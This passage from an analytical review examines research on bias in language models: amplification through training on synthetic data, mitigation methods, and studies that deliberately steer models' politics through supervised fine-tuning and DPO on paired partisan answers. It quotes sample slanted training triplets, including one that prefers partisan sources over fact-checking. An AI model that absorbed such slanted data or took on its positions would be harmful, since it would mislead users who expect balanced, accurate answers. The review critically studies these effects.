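| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

In the first round, the gender gap grew while the exam score barely moved, which supports Proskurina and colleagues' claim that bias can increase before general ability clearly fails. The later rounds are harder to interpret. With imitated examples, the gap returned almost to its starting level, but the exam score fell to chance. Accuracy on professions also fell, from about 80% to 72%, so the model became worse overall even as it appeared fairer.

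The untrained model's gap was 10.32, and training on human-written biographies alone had already raised it to 13.18. The first synthetic round raised it by about the same amount. Training on biographies seems to widen the gap regardless of who wrote them, and synthetic text then widens it further.

Other experiments found much less growth. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, and then trained each generation on text from the one before. ("Idempotent" means that repeating something has no further effect.) With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually persisted or faded. When a trait did grow, small changes to the setup could stop it. One model became steadily more superstitious when the first generation had learned from 24 examples, but with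 26 the trait almost vanished by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times, changing only the random seed of the later generations, and never reproduced the growth. In a similar test with free-form documents instead of chat answers, they found amplification in 12 of 270 trials.

They did find reliable amplification with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. In each cycle, they set the newest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then carried the trained weights into the next cycle, so each cycle pushed the model further from where it began. When they restarted every cycle from the original weights, the amplification mostly disappeared.

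This does not necessarily contradict the five-round results, because Roe and colleagues count a trait as amplified only if its score rises by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later. Changes as small as those in Llama's accuracy would fall far short of that threshold. They also studied traits that they had implanted with small datasets, whereas a model's associations between gender and work come from all of its earlier training.

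Restarting from the same weights does not seem to protect fully against gender bias. When Proskurina and colleagues also tried this, the gap rose over five rounds from 13.18 to 17.92 with continued openings and to 18.90 with imitated examples. Li and colleagues do not specify whether their rounds restarted from the same weights or carried the weights forward, so their result is harder to interpret.

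Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* gives an older example of bias growing. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on political news the model had generated. GPT-2 leaned further to the right with each cycle, even with model collapse under control.

A bias could also settle at some level instead of continuing to grow. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) looked for this without fine-tuning in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*. They had Google's Gemma-2-2b-it write new instructions from old ones over three generations, starting from sets with little, moderate or strong gender bias. They measured bias by how similar the texts were to typically male and female instructions. The share of biased instructions rose from 8.0% to 10.9% in the least biased set and fell from 27.3% to 20.3% in the most biased.

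Kattamuri and colleagues infer that the text drifts towards the model's own level of bias, around 11 to 13%. The strongest set had moved towards that level but was still far above it when they stopped. A second measure, which counts stereotyped pairings of pronouns and occupations, rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the mildest set and hardly changed in the strongest. Still, the idea of such a level is useful because it can explain how the same procedure increases bias in one case and reduces it in another.

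### Models that moved in favour of women

The direction of the gender effect depends on the model. Li and colleagues repeated the salary and hiring tests with four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-4o-mini, using a bias ratio of 50%.

| Model | Recommended salaries | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B) | larger increase for men | fewer women |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | larger increase for women | more women |
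| GPT-4o-mini | lower for men, higher for women | more women |

Larger Qwen3 models generally showed larger salary gaps. Li and colleagues take the full set of results as evidence that bias inheritance persists across architectures. But if a shift in either direction counts as inheritance, almost any change would confirm their claim. A more cautious reading is that a model's own synthetic data can change how it treats men and women, in a direction nobody can yet predict.

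GPT-4o-mini's shift in favour of women moved it further from equal treatment in hiring but closer to it in salaries. Before the synthetic data were added, the model chose women for roughly three quarters of the jobs, although half of the candidates were men. Afterwards it chose them for up to nearly nine in ten. Men's average salary fell from about $106,000 towards $102,000, while women's rose from about $94,000 towards $98,000.

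Fine-tuning amplified existing preferences in GPT-4o-mini's hiring and Llama's salaries, but it shrank an existing advantage for men in GPT-4o-mini's salaries, so amplification can't explain all the results.

Li and colleagues suggest that alignment training, which teaches a model values such as fairness and inclusiveness, may have led GPT-4o-mini to favour groups that have historically had fewer opportunities. The biographies it wrote may then have strengthened this tendency.

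The other models make it hard to accept this as the full explanation. Meta and Alibaba also align their chat models, yet Llama and Qwen3 both raised men's salaries more than women's. The DeepSeek model fits the explanation even less well. According to NVIDIA, which hosts a copy, developers distilled it from the larger DeepSeek-R1 by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on the larger model's outputs. DeepSeek did not add reinforcement learning for the smaller model, so it had less direct alignment training than one would expect if such training explained its move towards women. It could still have picked up DeepSeek-R1's tendencies from those outputs, so this case weakens the explanation without refuting it.

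Two other differences make it hard to compare the models. The GPT-4o-mini experiment used 89,600 biographies from seven professions, about 25 times as many as the Llama experiment. The study also mainly trains models on their own output. If GPT-4o-mini writes more flattering biographies of women than Llama does, the different results may come from the training text rather than from how the models learn. Training GPT-4o-mini on Llama's biographies, and Llama on GPT-4o-mini's, would separate these two explanations.

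### Three explanations by mismatch

Li and colleagues propose that synthetic data harmed Llama because it differs from reality in values, in groups and in the distribution of text. Each of these explanations can be checked against their own results.

The mismatch in values is between Llama's survey answers and those of real people, which agreed in roughly 35 to 60% of cases when Llama answered with a persona. If this mismatch caused the harm, the harm should have been greatest for Arabic and Chinese, where the mismatch was largest. Arabic fits, since stories about Arabic characters became more negative. But Li and colleagues selected Arabic and Portuguese as the cultures most affected in the stories, and they report only an occasional increase for Chinese. Because there were only four cultures, the Chinese result considerably weakens this explanation.

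The mismatch between groups is the excess of women in the neutral biographies, but this does not easily explain why accuracy on women fell. Extra examples of female software engineers and professors should make a model better at recognising them. Perhaps the synthetic women were so alike that they taught the model little about real ones, but then the problem is the quality of the biographies, not their number. Accuracy on women also fell with the templates that specify a gender, where the researchers could balance the data as they liked. The hiring results fit the mismatch explanation better, since the neutral prompt did the most harm there.

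The third mismatch is the separation between real and synthetic text in the model's internal representations. Only the cultural data with an explicit contextual persona lacked it. Li and colleagues report that this data still lowered scores on the bias-related tasks, so harm does not require separation. A wrong answer to a familiar question can apparently do damage without looking unusual. Their remedies also worked badly on this data. Every gender template produced separate clusters, so separation cannot explain why some of them did more harm than others.

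### Three remedies

Li and colleagues designed one remedy for each mismatch. All three leave the generation prompts alone and change what happens afterwards.

The simplest method was to insert the warning "The following text may contain bias." before each synthetic text in the training set. The researchers then fine-tuned the model as before, hoping it would recognise the bias and treat the text with caution. The method resembles inoculation prompts, which explicitly instruct the model to show the unwanted trait.

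The warning worked best for recognising professions, where it was the strongest of the three methods overall. It also helped with salaries, especially at a bias ratio of 50%, but helped only modestly with hiring at 5%. It did little for cultural bias. With contrastive single explicit data at a ratio of 5%, it sometimes made bias worse, and Li and colleagues suspect that it drew attention to the contrast between the groups.

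It is unclear whether the model understood the warning. The warning appears only in synthetic examples, so it also labels them as synthetic. A model could learn to associate the quirks of synthetic text with that label and behave normally when the label is absent. This would explain why the warning helped more when half of the examples included it. A control with a meaningless sentence in the same position would show whether the word "bias" matters.

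The second remedy, masking, removes the words that identify a group. Li and colleagues replaced words such as "Arabic" with a placeholder in the cultural data, and in the gender data they masked names and changed "he" and "she" to "they". Masking helped somewhat at a ratio of 5%, mainly in the cultural classification tasks, and with contrastive explicit data, where the group words are easy to find. At higher ratios it was usually too weak.

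The weakness is understandable, given that De-Arteaga and colleagues still found much of the gender gap after deleting names and pronouns from real biographies. Masking can also remove useful information. A survey question for "a person influenced by [MASK] culture" may have several answers in the training set, one for each hidden culture, and the model can only learn a blend of them because it can't tell which applies.

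The third remedy changes the training objective. The model turns each question and answer into a vector $\phi(x,y)$, taken from its final hidden layer. Li and colleagues averaged these vectors over the real examples, which gives $\bar{\phi}_{\text{real}}$, and over the synthetic ones, which gives $\bar{\phi}_{\text{syn}}$. They then penalised the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \lVert \bar{\phi}_{\text{real}} - \bar{\phi}_{\text{syn}} \rVert^2.$$

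The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the penalty is the squared distance between the averages. Li and colleagues added this penalty to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, so the model learned both to answer correctly and to represent real and synthetic text similarly.

This was the best remedy for bias in salaries and hiring. It reduced the salary gap in nearly all cases and helped in hiring at ratios up to 20%. It also worked well for recognising professions after training on contrastive explicit data. When half the data was synthetic, the model still did slightly worse with some templates than when it was trained without synthetic text. The method did poorly on cultural data from contextual explicit prompts because the two averages were already close, so the penalty had little difference to reduce.

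The penalty only requires the averages to match, so it can disappear even when the synthetic text has none of the variety of the real text. For example, if the vectors had a single dimension, with half of the real biographies at −1, half at +1, and all the synthetic ones at 0, both averages would be 0. The penalty also doesn't change what the synthetic text says, so if a synthetic answer is a stereotype, the ordinary part of the loss still trains the model to give it.

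The measured benefits also deserve some caution. On the cultural classification tasks, average results with and without the remedies differ by about one point or less. Li and colleagues also focused on the conditions in which synthetic data had done the most harm. Some of those conditions probably looked so bad partly by chance, so a second training run would tend to look better even if the remedy did nothing. The p-values for the three remedies (0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the added loss) are not small enough to rule out this explanation.

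With GPT-4o-mini, the task was the reverse, to raise men's salaries and hiring rates. The warning raised men's salaries for almost every template, but it clearly improved hiring only with the neutral prompt and the two contextual explicit prompts. Masking raised men's salaries in almost all cases and also raised their share of hires, but a gap between men and women remained.

A developer could also change who appears in the data. Kattamuri and colleagues paired each gendered instruction with its opposite, so that a "male nurse" accompanied a female one. They trained a simple classifier to predict whether an instruction was associated with men or women, and measured the gap between its two probabilities. The average gap fell from 0.207 to 0.018. Adding the same number of neutral instructions instead gave a gap of 0.219, so the reduction came from the balance and not the amount of text. But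 a classifier trained on equal numbers of male and female examples will tend towards equal probabilities almost by construction. The researchers did not fine-tune a language model on the balanced data to see whether it would hire or pay people more equally.

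## Training on paired left-wing and right-wing answers

Pairing opposite texts can balance a dataset, as with the male and female nurses, but it can also produce a slant. In 2024 two research groups had a language model write a left-wing and a right-wing answer to the same political questions and trained other models on the results. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of a model on the left-wing answers and another on the right-wing answers. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, put both answers into a single training example, one as preferred and the other as rejected. Both groups' models are now several generations old, but later researchers have reused the data and methods on newer ones.

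### Six thousand questions with two answers each

Chen and colleagues built their dataset, IdeoINST, from OpinionQA, a collection of about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They selected the questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science, then gave GPT-4 five at a time and had it write 20 more on the same topic. They discarded any new question worded too much like an existing one and continued until each topic had at least 1,000. Immigration grew from 37 survey questions to 1,042, so the dataset largely reflects the disputes among Americans that GPT-4 generated questions about.

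GPT-4 also wrote the answers. The prompt asked for answers of fewer than 100 words that took a left-leaning or right-leaning perspective without naming it. For example, one question is whether taking a hard line on immigration implies a lack of compassion. The left-leaning answer is yes, because a hard line overlooks the human element, while the right-leaning answer is no, because it puts citizens' safety and economic stability first. Chen and colleagues withheld the answers to stop others from using them to bias models, but they published the questions and the prompt, so anyone with a similar model can generate new answers.

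The right-leaning answers are less consistently partisan than the left-leaning ones. When GPT-4 classified its own answers, it labelled at least 97% of the left-leaning ones as left on every topic except science (71%). It labelled about 88% of the right-leaning answers on guns, the economy and immigration as right, but only 53% on race, 43% on gender and 35% on science. It labelled most of the remaining right-leaning answers as neutral. One "right-leaning" answer about women's rights only warns against overemphasising one group and recommends balance. Chen and colleagues reasonably point out that some neutral examples will not stop a model from moving rightward, but the imbalance makes it hard to compare the effects of left-wing and right-wing training.

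### From answer shares to a bias shift

Chen and colleagues' bias score, the average of GPT-4's labels from −1 (left) to +1 (right), is the same as the share of right-wing answers minus the share of left-wing ones:

$$S = p_{\text{right}} - p_{\text{left}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about public transport, and 60 answers are left-wing, 10 neutral and 30 right-wing. Its score is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. After fine-tuning, 20 answers are left-wing, 50 neutral and 30 right-wing, so the score is +0.10 and the bias shift is +0.40. The model has moved to the right on this scale because it gives fewer left-wing answers, although the number of right-wing answers has not changed.

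Chen and colleagues' test prompt asks for a response that "reflects a distinct political ideology" and gives right, left and neutral as examples. The score therefore measures which side a model takes when asked to take one, and ordinary users might see milder answers.

### How one topic moved the others

For each topic and side, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 question-answer pairs. They first used GPT-3.5 to remove questions that also concerned another topic. This filter checked only the questions, so an answer about immigration might still have mentioned race or wages.

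The following table shows what happened to Llama-2-7B after training on right-leaning answers about gender. The shifts follow from the published answer shares.

| Test topic | Left-wing answers (%) | Neutral (%) | Right-wing (%) | Bias shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 87.6 → 9.2 | 2.9 → 47.5 | 9.5 → 43.3 | +1.12 |
| Economy | 83.0 → 10.9 | 0.1 → 19.5 | 16.9 → 69.7 | +1.25 |
| Race | 89.2 → 10.1 | 4.3 → 46.7 | 6.5 → 43.2 | +1.16 |
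| Immigration | 50.0 → 24.8 | 1.9 → 28.0 | 48.1 → 47.2 | +0.24 |
| Crime and guns | 51.8 → 28.0 | 2.1 → 26.4 | 46.1 → 45.6 | +0.23 |
| Science | 38.6 → 13.6 | 23.0 → 63.8 | 38.4 → 22.6 | +0.09 |

The model moved at least as far on the economy and race as on gender. On the other three topics, it replaced left-wing answers with neutral ones and did not give more right-wing answers. On science, it gave far fewer right-wing answers than before, but its score still moved slightly to the right. GPT-4 itself classified about half of the right-leaning gender answers as neutral, so the model may just have learned to answer neutrally.

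GPT-3.5 gives much clearer evidence of transfer. After the same training, its share of right-wing answers rose from 9% to 84% on the economy, from 31% to 84% on immigration and from 33% to 87% on guns. Even on science it rose from 5% to 36%.

The large rightward shifts that Chen and colleagues stress do not show that right-wing data have a stronger effect than left-wing data, because a model's starting point limits how far it can move in each direction. Llama-2-7B began at −0.83 on race, so it could move at most 0.17 to the left but up to 1.83 to the right.

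In one case, training on right-leaning immigration answers seems to have moved Llama-2-7B's score on guns to the left, from −0.06 to −0.25. The copy trained on left-leaning immigration answers moved further left, to −0.57. Both copies were trained on the same questions, with answers by the same writer and under the same length limit, so general effects of fine-tuning should appear in both. Something about the training apparently moved both copies left on guns, and the slant of the answers produced a gap of 0.31 between them. The main advantage of paired answers is that each copy serves as a rough control for the other.

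Chen and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B moved to the left when they trained it only on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions and answers. This result also supports the idea of a general leftward drift. They used this control only when they tested mixtures of slanted and ordinary data.

### A hundred examples, or two in every hundred

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of gender examples used to fine-tune Llama-2-7B and measured its political leaning on the economy, race and immigration. With only 100 left-leaning examples, its score fell close to −1 on the first two topics and to about −0.7 on immigration, where it had started near zero. With 100 right-leaning examples, it moved clearly to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration.

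To test dilution, they mixed 1,000 slanted gender examples with all of Alpaca, so about 2% of the data was slanted. The model still shifted substantially, which shows that a large amount of ordinary data did not cancel the effect of the slanted examples. But this mixture also contained 1,000 slanted examples, so the result does not show that 20 in a dataset of 1,000 would have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more susceptible, since GPT-3.5 moved furthest and the small GPT-2-XL moved less. But they compared only four models and had to assume GPT-3.5's size. Llama-2-13B moved less than the smaller Llama-2-7B, which they attribute to the 13B model leaning further left before fine-tuning.

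### Did the judge model only recognise a style?

GPT-4 both wrote the training answers and graded the test answers. A fine-tuned model might have picked up phrases that GPT-4 uses when it writes as a conservative, such as appeals to individual responsibility. GPT-4 could then recognise those phrases and report a change of ideology when mainly the wording had changed.

GPT-4 agreed fairly well with human graders. Its Cohen's kappa with three annotators was between 0.70 and 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It recognised left-wing and right-wing answers well (F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.85) but neutral ones poorly (0.42). This makes many of Llama's rightward shifts less certain, because they depend on the neutral label.

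But people can recognise a style too, so Chen and colleagues also tested the models with different questions and scoring. They used the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis, though researchers dispute how well it suits language models. The test's own scoring method depends on agreement with the statements, so partisan phrasing should matter much less. Left-trained models moved towards the libertarian left and right-trained models towards the authoritarian right, whatever the training topic.

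*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning moved models' scores on this test regardless of the training content. Such a shift cannot explain Chen and colleagues' result, because it would not move left-trained and right-trained copies in opposite directions.

Another model, Claude 3 Sonnet, then graded the same answers as left, neutral or right. GPT-3.5 still showed large rightward shifts of 0.63 to 0.89. Llama-2-7B's rightward shifts shrank to between 0.03 and 0.34, while its leftward shifts were between 0.52 and 0.71. Right-leaning answers about race had moved Llama by 1.34 on IdeoINST's economic questions, but they moved it by only 0.03 here. Lack of room on the scale cannot explain the small rightward shifts, because a leftward shift of 0.71 requires a starting score of at least −0.29, and even a model that starts at zero has plenty of room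 to move right. The objection about style fails for GPT-3.5, but style or the format of the questions may explain part of Llama's rightward movement.

### Training with a rejected answer

Agiza and colleagues used paired answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that produced reliable amplification in Roe and colleagues' repeated training. Each example is a triplet of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. The loss to reduce is

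$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely an answer has become relative to the reference. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) writes β times each logarithm as a reward, so the loss falls when the preferred answer's reward rises above the rejected one's. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the reference. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to lower the loss.

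In one triplet from the right-leaning dataset, the prompt is a request for an analysis of how President Biden's policies affected the American economy and society. The preferred answer describes devastating consequences that harmed millions of Americans, and the rejected one describes positive consequences that improved millions of lives. The reference model might give the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40 (these numbers are invented). When training starts, the model being trained is identical to the reference model, so the term in brackets is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

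After some training, the preferred answer has risen to −50 and the rejected one has fallen to −55. The two logarithms are +10 and −15, so the bracket is 25. With β = 0.1, the value Agiza and colleagues used, σ(2.5) is 0.92 and the loss is only 0.08.

If the log-probability of the preferred right-wing answer had risen to −50 while that of the left-wing answer stayed at −40, the left-wing answer would still be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. Supervised fine-tuning can produce this result because it raises the probability of the answers in the training set without targeting any particular alternative. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) notes that this method does not explicitly contrast desired and undesired behaviour. DPO uses the rejected answer to identify which alternative to make less likely.

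The comparison also focuses training on the differences between the answers. Both answers about Biden are identical up to "a multitude of". The model gives these words the same probability in both answers, so they cancel out of the bracket. Training acts on what follows, "devastating" in one answer and "positive" in the other. Imitation would also train the model on the shared opening.

The loss does not separate political differences between the two answers from other differences. To keep the answers comparable, Agiza and colleagues asked for rejected answers of similar length and with similar argument points. The question in another of their triplets is how the model ensures that its sources are credible. The preferred answer relies on conservative think tanks, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected one cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking websites.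 A model trained on this triplet learns to favour conservative sources, and also not to describe a sensible way to check facts.

Another risk is that both answers become less likely, because the loss depends only on the gap. If the preferred answer in the Biden example fell to −65 and the rejected one to −70, the bracket would still be 25 and the loss would be the same. The lost probability would go to other text that nobody had chosen.

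### Why raw social media posts worked badly

Agiza and colleagues took right-wing material from Truth Social, a platform with a largely conservative audience, and left-wing material from Reddit communities associated with the Democrats. The larger model Llama3-70B rated each post from 0 to 3, where 0 meant the post had no political content, 1 meant it took the opposite side from the one intended, and 2 or 3 meant it was usable. The researchers then trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B with LoRA.

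They report that training on unstructured text without instructions was an inefficient way to produce the intended bias. This makes sense because training on bare posts teaches a model to write posts, while the test measures how it responds to statements. They therefore used Llama3-70B to write an instruction for each post to answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples, and models trained on them moved in the intended directions.

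But these models also learned the posts' loose arguments and inconsistent style. One version of Llama3-8B agreed that controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, on the grounds that unemployment is a sign of a bad economy. A Mistral model trained on the left-leaning posts called itself a libertarian and ended its answer with the stray words "can't afford it."

For the preference datasets, Llama3-70B therefore wrote both answers, using the posts only as a source of topics. These datasets were smaller, with 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning triplets. Exact replication would be difficult because the printed prompt for the preferred right-leaning answers is a request for the views of the Democratic Party, and the corresponding left-leaning prompt is blank. This is probably a printing error, since the sample triplets have conservative preferred answers.

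Agiza and colleagues tracked the models during training with the Political Compass Test and with prompts about the Republican Party, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and the model's own ideology. GPT-4 scored the responses from 0 (very left-leaning) to 20 (very right-leaning). The right-trained Llama model's scores moved towards 20, and DPO moved the left-trained and right-trained models in their intended directions. The paper reports these results only in plots, with no table of final scores and no repeated runs, so the direction of the change is much clearer than its size.

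The DPO models also wrote longer and more coherent answers, but this may be entirely because their training text was better. It came from a capable language model, while the other models learned from text by social media users. The method section describes an intermediate dataset, which used answers by Llama3-70B but trained the model by ordinary imitation. Testing it would have separated the effect of DPO from that of the training text, but the evaluation leaves it out.

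### Two ways to use the same pair

The phrase "training on paired answers" can describe two methods that use the pairs differently. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on the right-wing answers is never trained on the left-wing ones. The pairing only lets the researchers compare two models that differ in the slant of their data. DPO trains one model on both answers in each pair, and the contrast between them directly determines how the weights change.

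In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a single Llama-2 model on about 4.7 million tweets each from liberals and conservatives. The instruction before each tweet named the side, such as a request for a liberal perspective on a particular person or subject. The model could then write for either side on request. It reproduced partisan differences in emotion and moral language better than differences in stance. Because the training prompt always names the side, this method is less likely to make a model adopt one side by default.

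None of these studies trains the same model on the same pairs with both imitation and DPO. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) come close in *Digital Pantheon*, which uses Google's Gemma-3 27B to simulate coalition talks between Flemish parties. They had the model write triplets based on each party's 2019 manifesto, then trained a separate adapter for each party, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO on the same triplets. They argue that imitation only adds a partisan style to a model that still tends towards neutrality and returns to it when challenged, and that DPO is needed to suppress this tendency.

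Yet they measured only the finished system and left a comparison of its parts to future work. GPT-3.5's results contradict a strong version of their argument, since imitation alone changed most of its economic answers from left-wing to right-wing. DPO could still make a position harder to change through argument, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The choice of rejected answer also complicates the comparison. In Van Mulders and colleagues' triplets, the rejected answer either argues for an opposing ideology or avoids taking a position. The model learns which side to take from the first kind and to take a side at all from the second. For a fair test, researchers could train copies of one model on IdeoINST's right-leaning answers by imitation and by DPO, using left-wing rejected answers for one DPO copy and neutral ones for another. They could then measure every copy's political leaning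 on untrained topics and argue with it to see whether it changes its position.

### Results on newer models

The basic effect has appeared in several newer models. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rightwing GPT and Leftwing GPT gave policy recommendations that mostly matched their intended sides. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) applies DPO to multilingual models, using left-leaning and right-leaning data from English-language party manifestos. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that fine-tuning also helps models represent finer divisions than left and right, although neighbouring positions remain hard to separate. Adding an explicit political prompt to the fine-tuned models brought little further improvement. Graham and colleagues found with GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3 that the training data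 need not be openly political.

Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.2-1B and asked for open responses to 105 political statements. The original GPT-3.5 avoided taking a position in 92.6% of its responses, compared with 0.4% for the left-trained version and 1.7% for the right-trained one. For Llama, the rate fell from 55.0% to 3.5% with left-wing training and 12.6% with right-wing training. Partisan training therefore changed how often the models gave an opinion as well as which opinion they gave. The IdeoINST tests largely miss this change because their prompts ask for a political leaning. Wachter and colleagues had no neutral fine-tune for comparison, so some of the drop might come from training on short, direct answers of any kind.

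The closest replication of the transfer between topics comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained four models on right-leaning IdeoINST answers about one topic at a time. They then measured the bias shift on each of the other five topics and took the root mean square, which gives the typical size of the shift but not its direction. They also tried to prevent the transfer by freezing certain neurons, the small units inside a model whose activity helps determine its output. Averaged over the six training topics, their results were:

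| Model | Typical shift on other topics | With neurons frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.56 | 0.36 |

The transfer is clear in all four models. The larger Llama model shifted more than the smaller one, but the reverse was true for the two Qwen models, which casts further doubt on whether larger models are generally more susceptible. The sizes of these shifts are not comparable with those from 2024, because the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, had to label every answer left or right, so a cautious answer that GPT-4 might have labeled neutral counted as fully partisan.

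To find the neurons, Zhang and colleagues trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of the model for each topic and looked for neurons whose activity differed most between the two. They classed neurons that stood out for all six topics as general political neurons, and those that stood out for particular topics as topic-specific. When they copied the general neurons' activity from a right-trained Llama-3.1-8B into the original model, its answers moved rightward across topics. Copying the topic-specific neurons' activity mainly affected answers on their own topic. The transfer may therefore occur because training on one topic changes parts of the model that also influence its answers on others.

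Zhang and colleagues report that freezing the general neurons during training reduced the transfer by about 20%. For three of the models, the typical shift fell by about 0.20, for example from 0.63 to 0.42. That is a proportional reduction of 33% to 40%, so they seem to have understated their result. The benefit was uneven, and for Llama-3.1-8B trained on science, the typical shift fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. Freezing randomly chosen neurons usually made little difference, but for the same model trained on race it raised the shift from 0.52 to 0.72. Freezing random neurons can therefore change a single result by as much as the method's average benefit, so repeated runs would be needed to judge the results for individual topics.

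## Narrow data in the voice of an economist, a music fan or a wellness writer

The IdeoINST answers were partisan on guns, race and immigration, so it is not very surprising that training on them made models partisan. Graham and colleagues asked whether data that looked harmless could do the same. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, each on 50 to 200 answers about one subject, such as tax policy, country music or food safety, and tested them on subjects absent from the data. Many of the models still moved left or right, and some became more credulous. Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation.

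### A specialist who never mentions a party

For the main economics datasets, the researchers wrote 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, answered each question three times in a single call, as a balanced textbook, a left-leaning school of economics and a right-leaning one. The generation prompt defined the left-leaning school by its emphasis on market failures and the distribution of income, and the right-leaning school by its emphasis on government failures and incentives. All three answers had to be dry, academic and equally credible. They could not mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics, or use moralistic language about fairness or freedom.

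On the tax question, the right-leaning answer recommends low rates on narrow, well-defined bases and warns that taxing capital is inefficient. The left-leaning answer recommends taxing a broad base progressively, including capital gains. A respectable economist could have written either answer, but only the vocabulary is neutral. A reader who knows the debate would recognise the side within a sentence or two. The data are innocuous mainly in the sense that a moderation filter would not flag them.

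The other datasets use different specialists:

| Subject | Voices | Examples per model |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced academics | 200 |
| Business and finance | the same three positions, as a finance chief or analyst | 62 |
| Musical taste | a country fan; a fan of pop, indie and hip-hop | 100 |
| Musical aesthetics | a classical connoisseur; a defender of popular music | about 150 |
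| Food safety | a risk scientist; an accurate wellness writer; a pseudoscientific one | 100 |
| Personnel policy | a consultant focused on diversity and inclusion | 50 |
| Supplements | a salesperson | 50 |

The pseudoscientific answers are false by design. Some of the other answers are more openly ideological than the economics ones. The country music fan wants children to hear songs whose lyrics "aren't filthy", and the personnel consultant warns that repeatedly misgendering a colleague can amount to harassment. These answers contain moral judgements, so a political shift after training on them is easier to explain.

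### Breadth and amplification

A judge model, again GPT-4.1, scored each test answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each topic, the researchers averaged the bias shift over all test prompts. If topic $k$ has $n_k$ prompts and $s(p, m)$ is the average score of model $m$ over repeated answers to prompt $p$, the shift of $m$ from the base model $m_0$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}_k(m) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{p \in k}\bigl[s(p, m) - s(p, m_0)\bigr].$$

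Breadth is the range of untrained topics on which this shift is significantly different from zero.

The second measure, amplification, compares fine-tuning with few-shot prompting, which means putting a few examples in the prompt and leaving the weights alone. Graham and colleagues gave the base model five question-answer pairs from the training set and told it to continue in the same style, perspective and values on all topics. If $m_{\text{ft}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $m_{\text{fs}}$ the base model with these examples in its prompt, the amplification on topic $k$ is

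$$A_k = \bar{\Delta}_k(m_{\text{ft}}) - \bar{\Delta}_k(m_{\text{fs}}).$$

On questions about history before 1900, for instance, fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved the score by −0.22, while five examples moved it by +0.01, for a difference, or amplification, of −0.23.

### From tax policy to criminal justice

The average shift across untrained topics was −0.186 for the right-leaning economics model and +0.168 for the left-leaning one. More detailed tables for the same models give −0.20 and +0.20 over ten political and cultural topics, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Both models moved significantly on all ten topics. The largest shift was −0.32, for the right-leaning model on criminal justice. The models also moved on everyday matters such as consumer preferences (−0.18 and +0.16), but much less on a control set about hobbies and practical skills (−0.02 and +0.05).

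The two shifts are about the same size, but GPT-4.1 started slightly left of the midpoint, at about 0.58 on the ten topics. A shift of 0.20 in either direction takes it to 0.38 or 0.78, so the left-leaning model ended more than twice as far from the midpoint as the right-leaning one.

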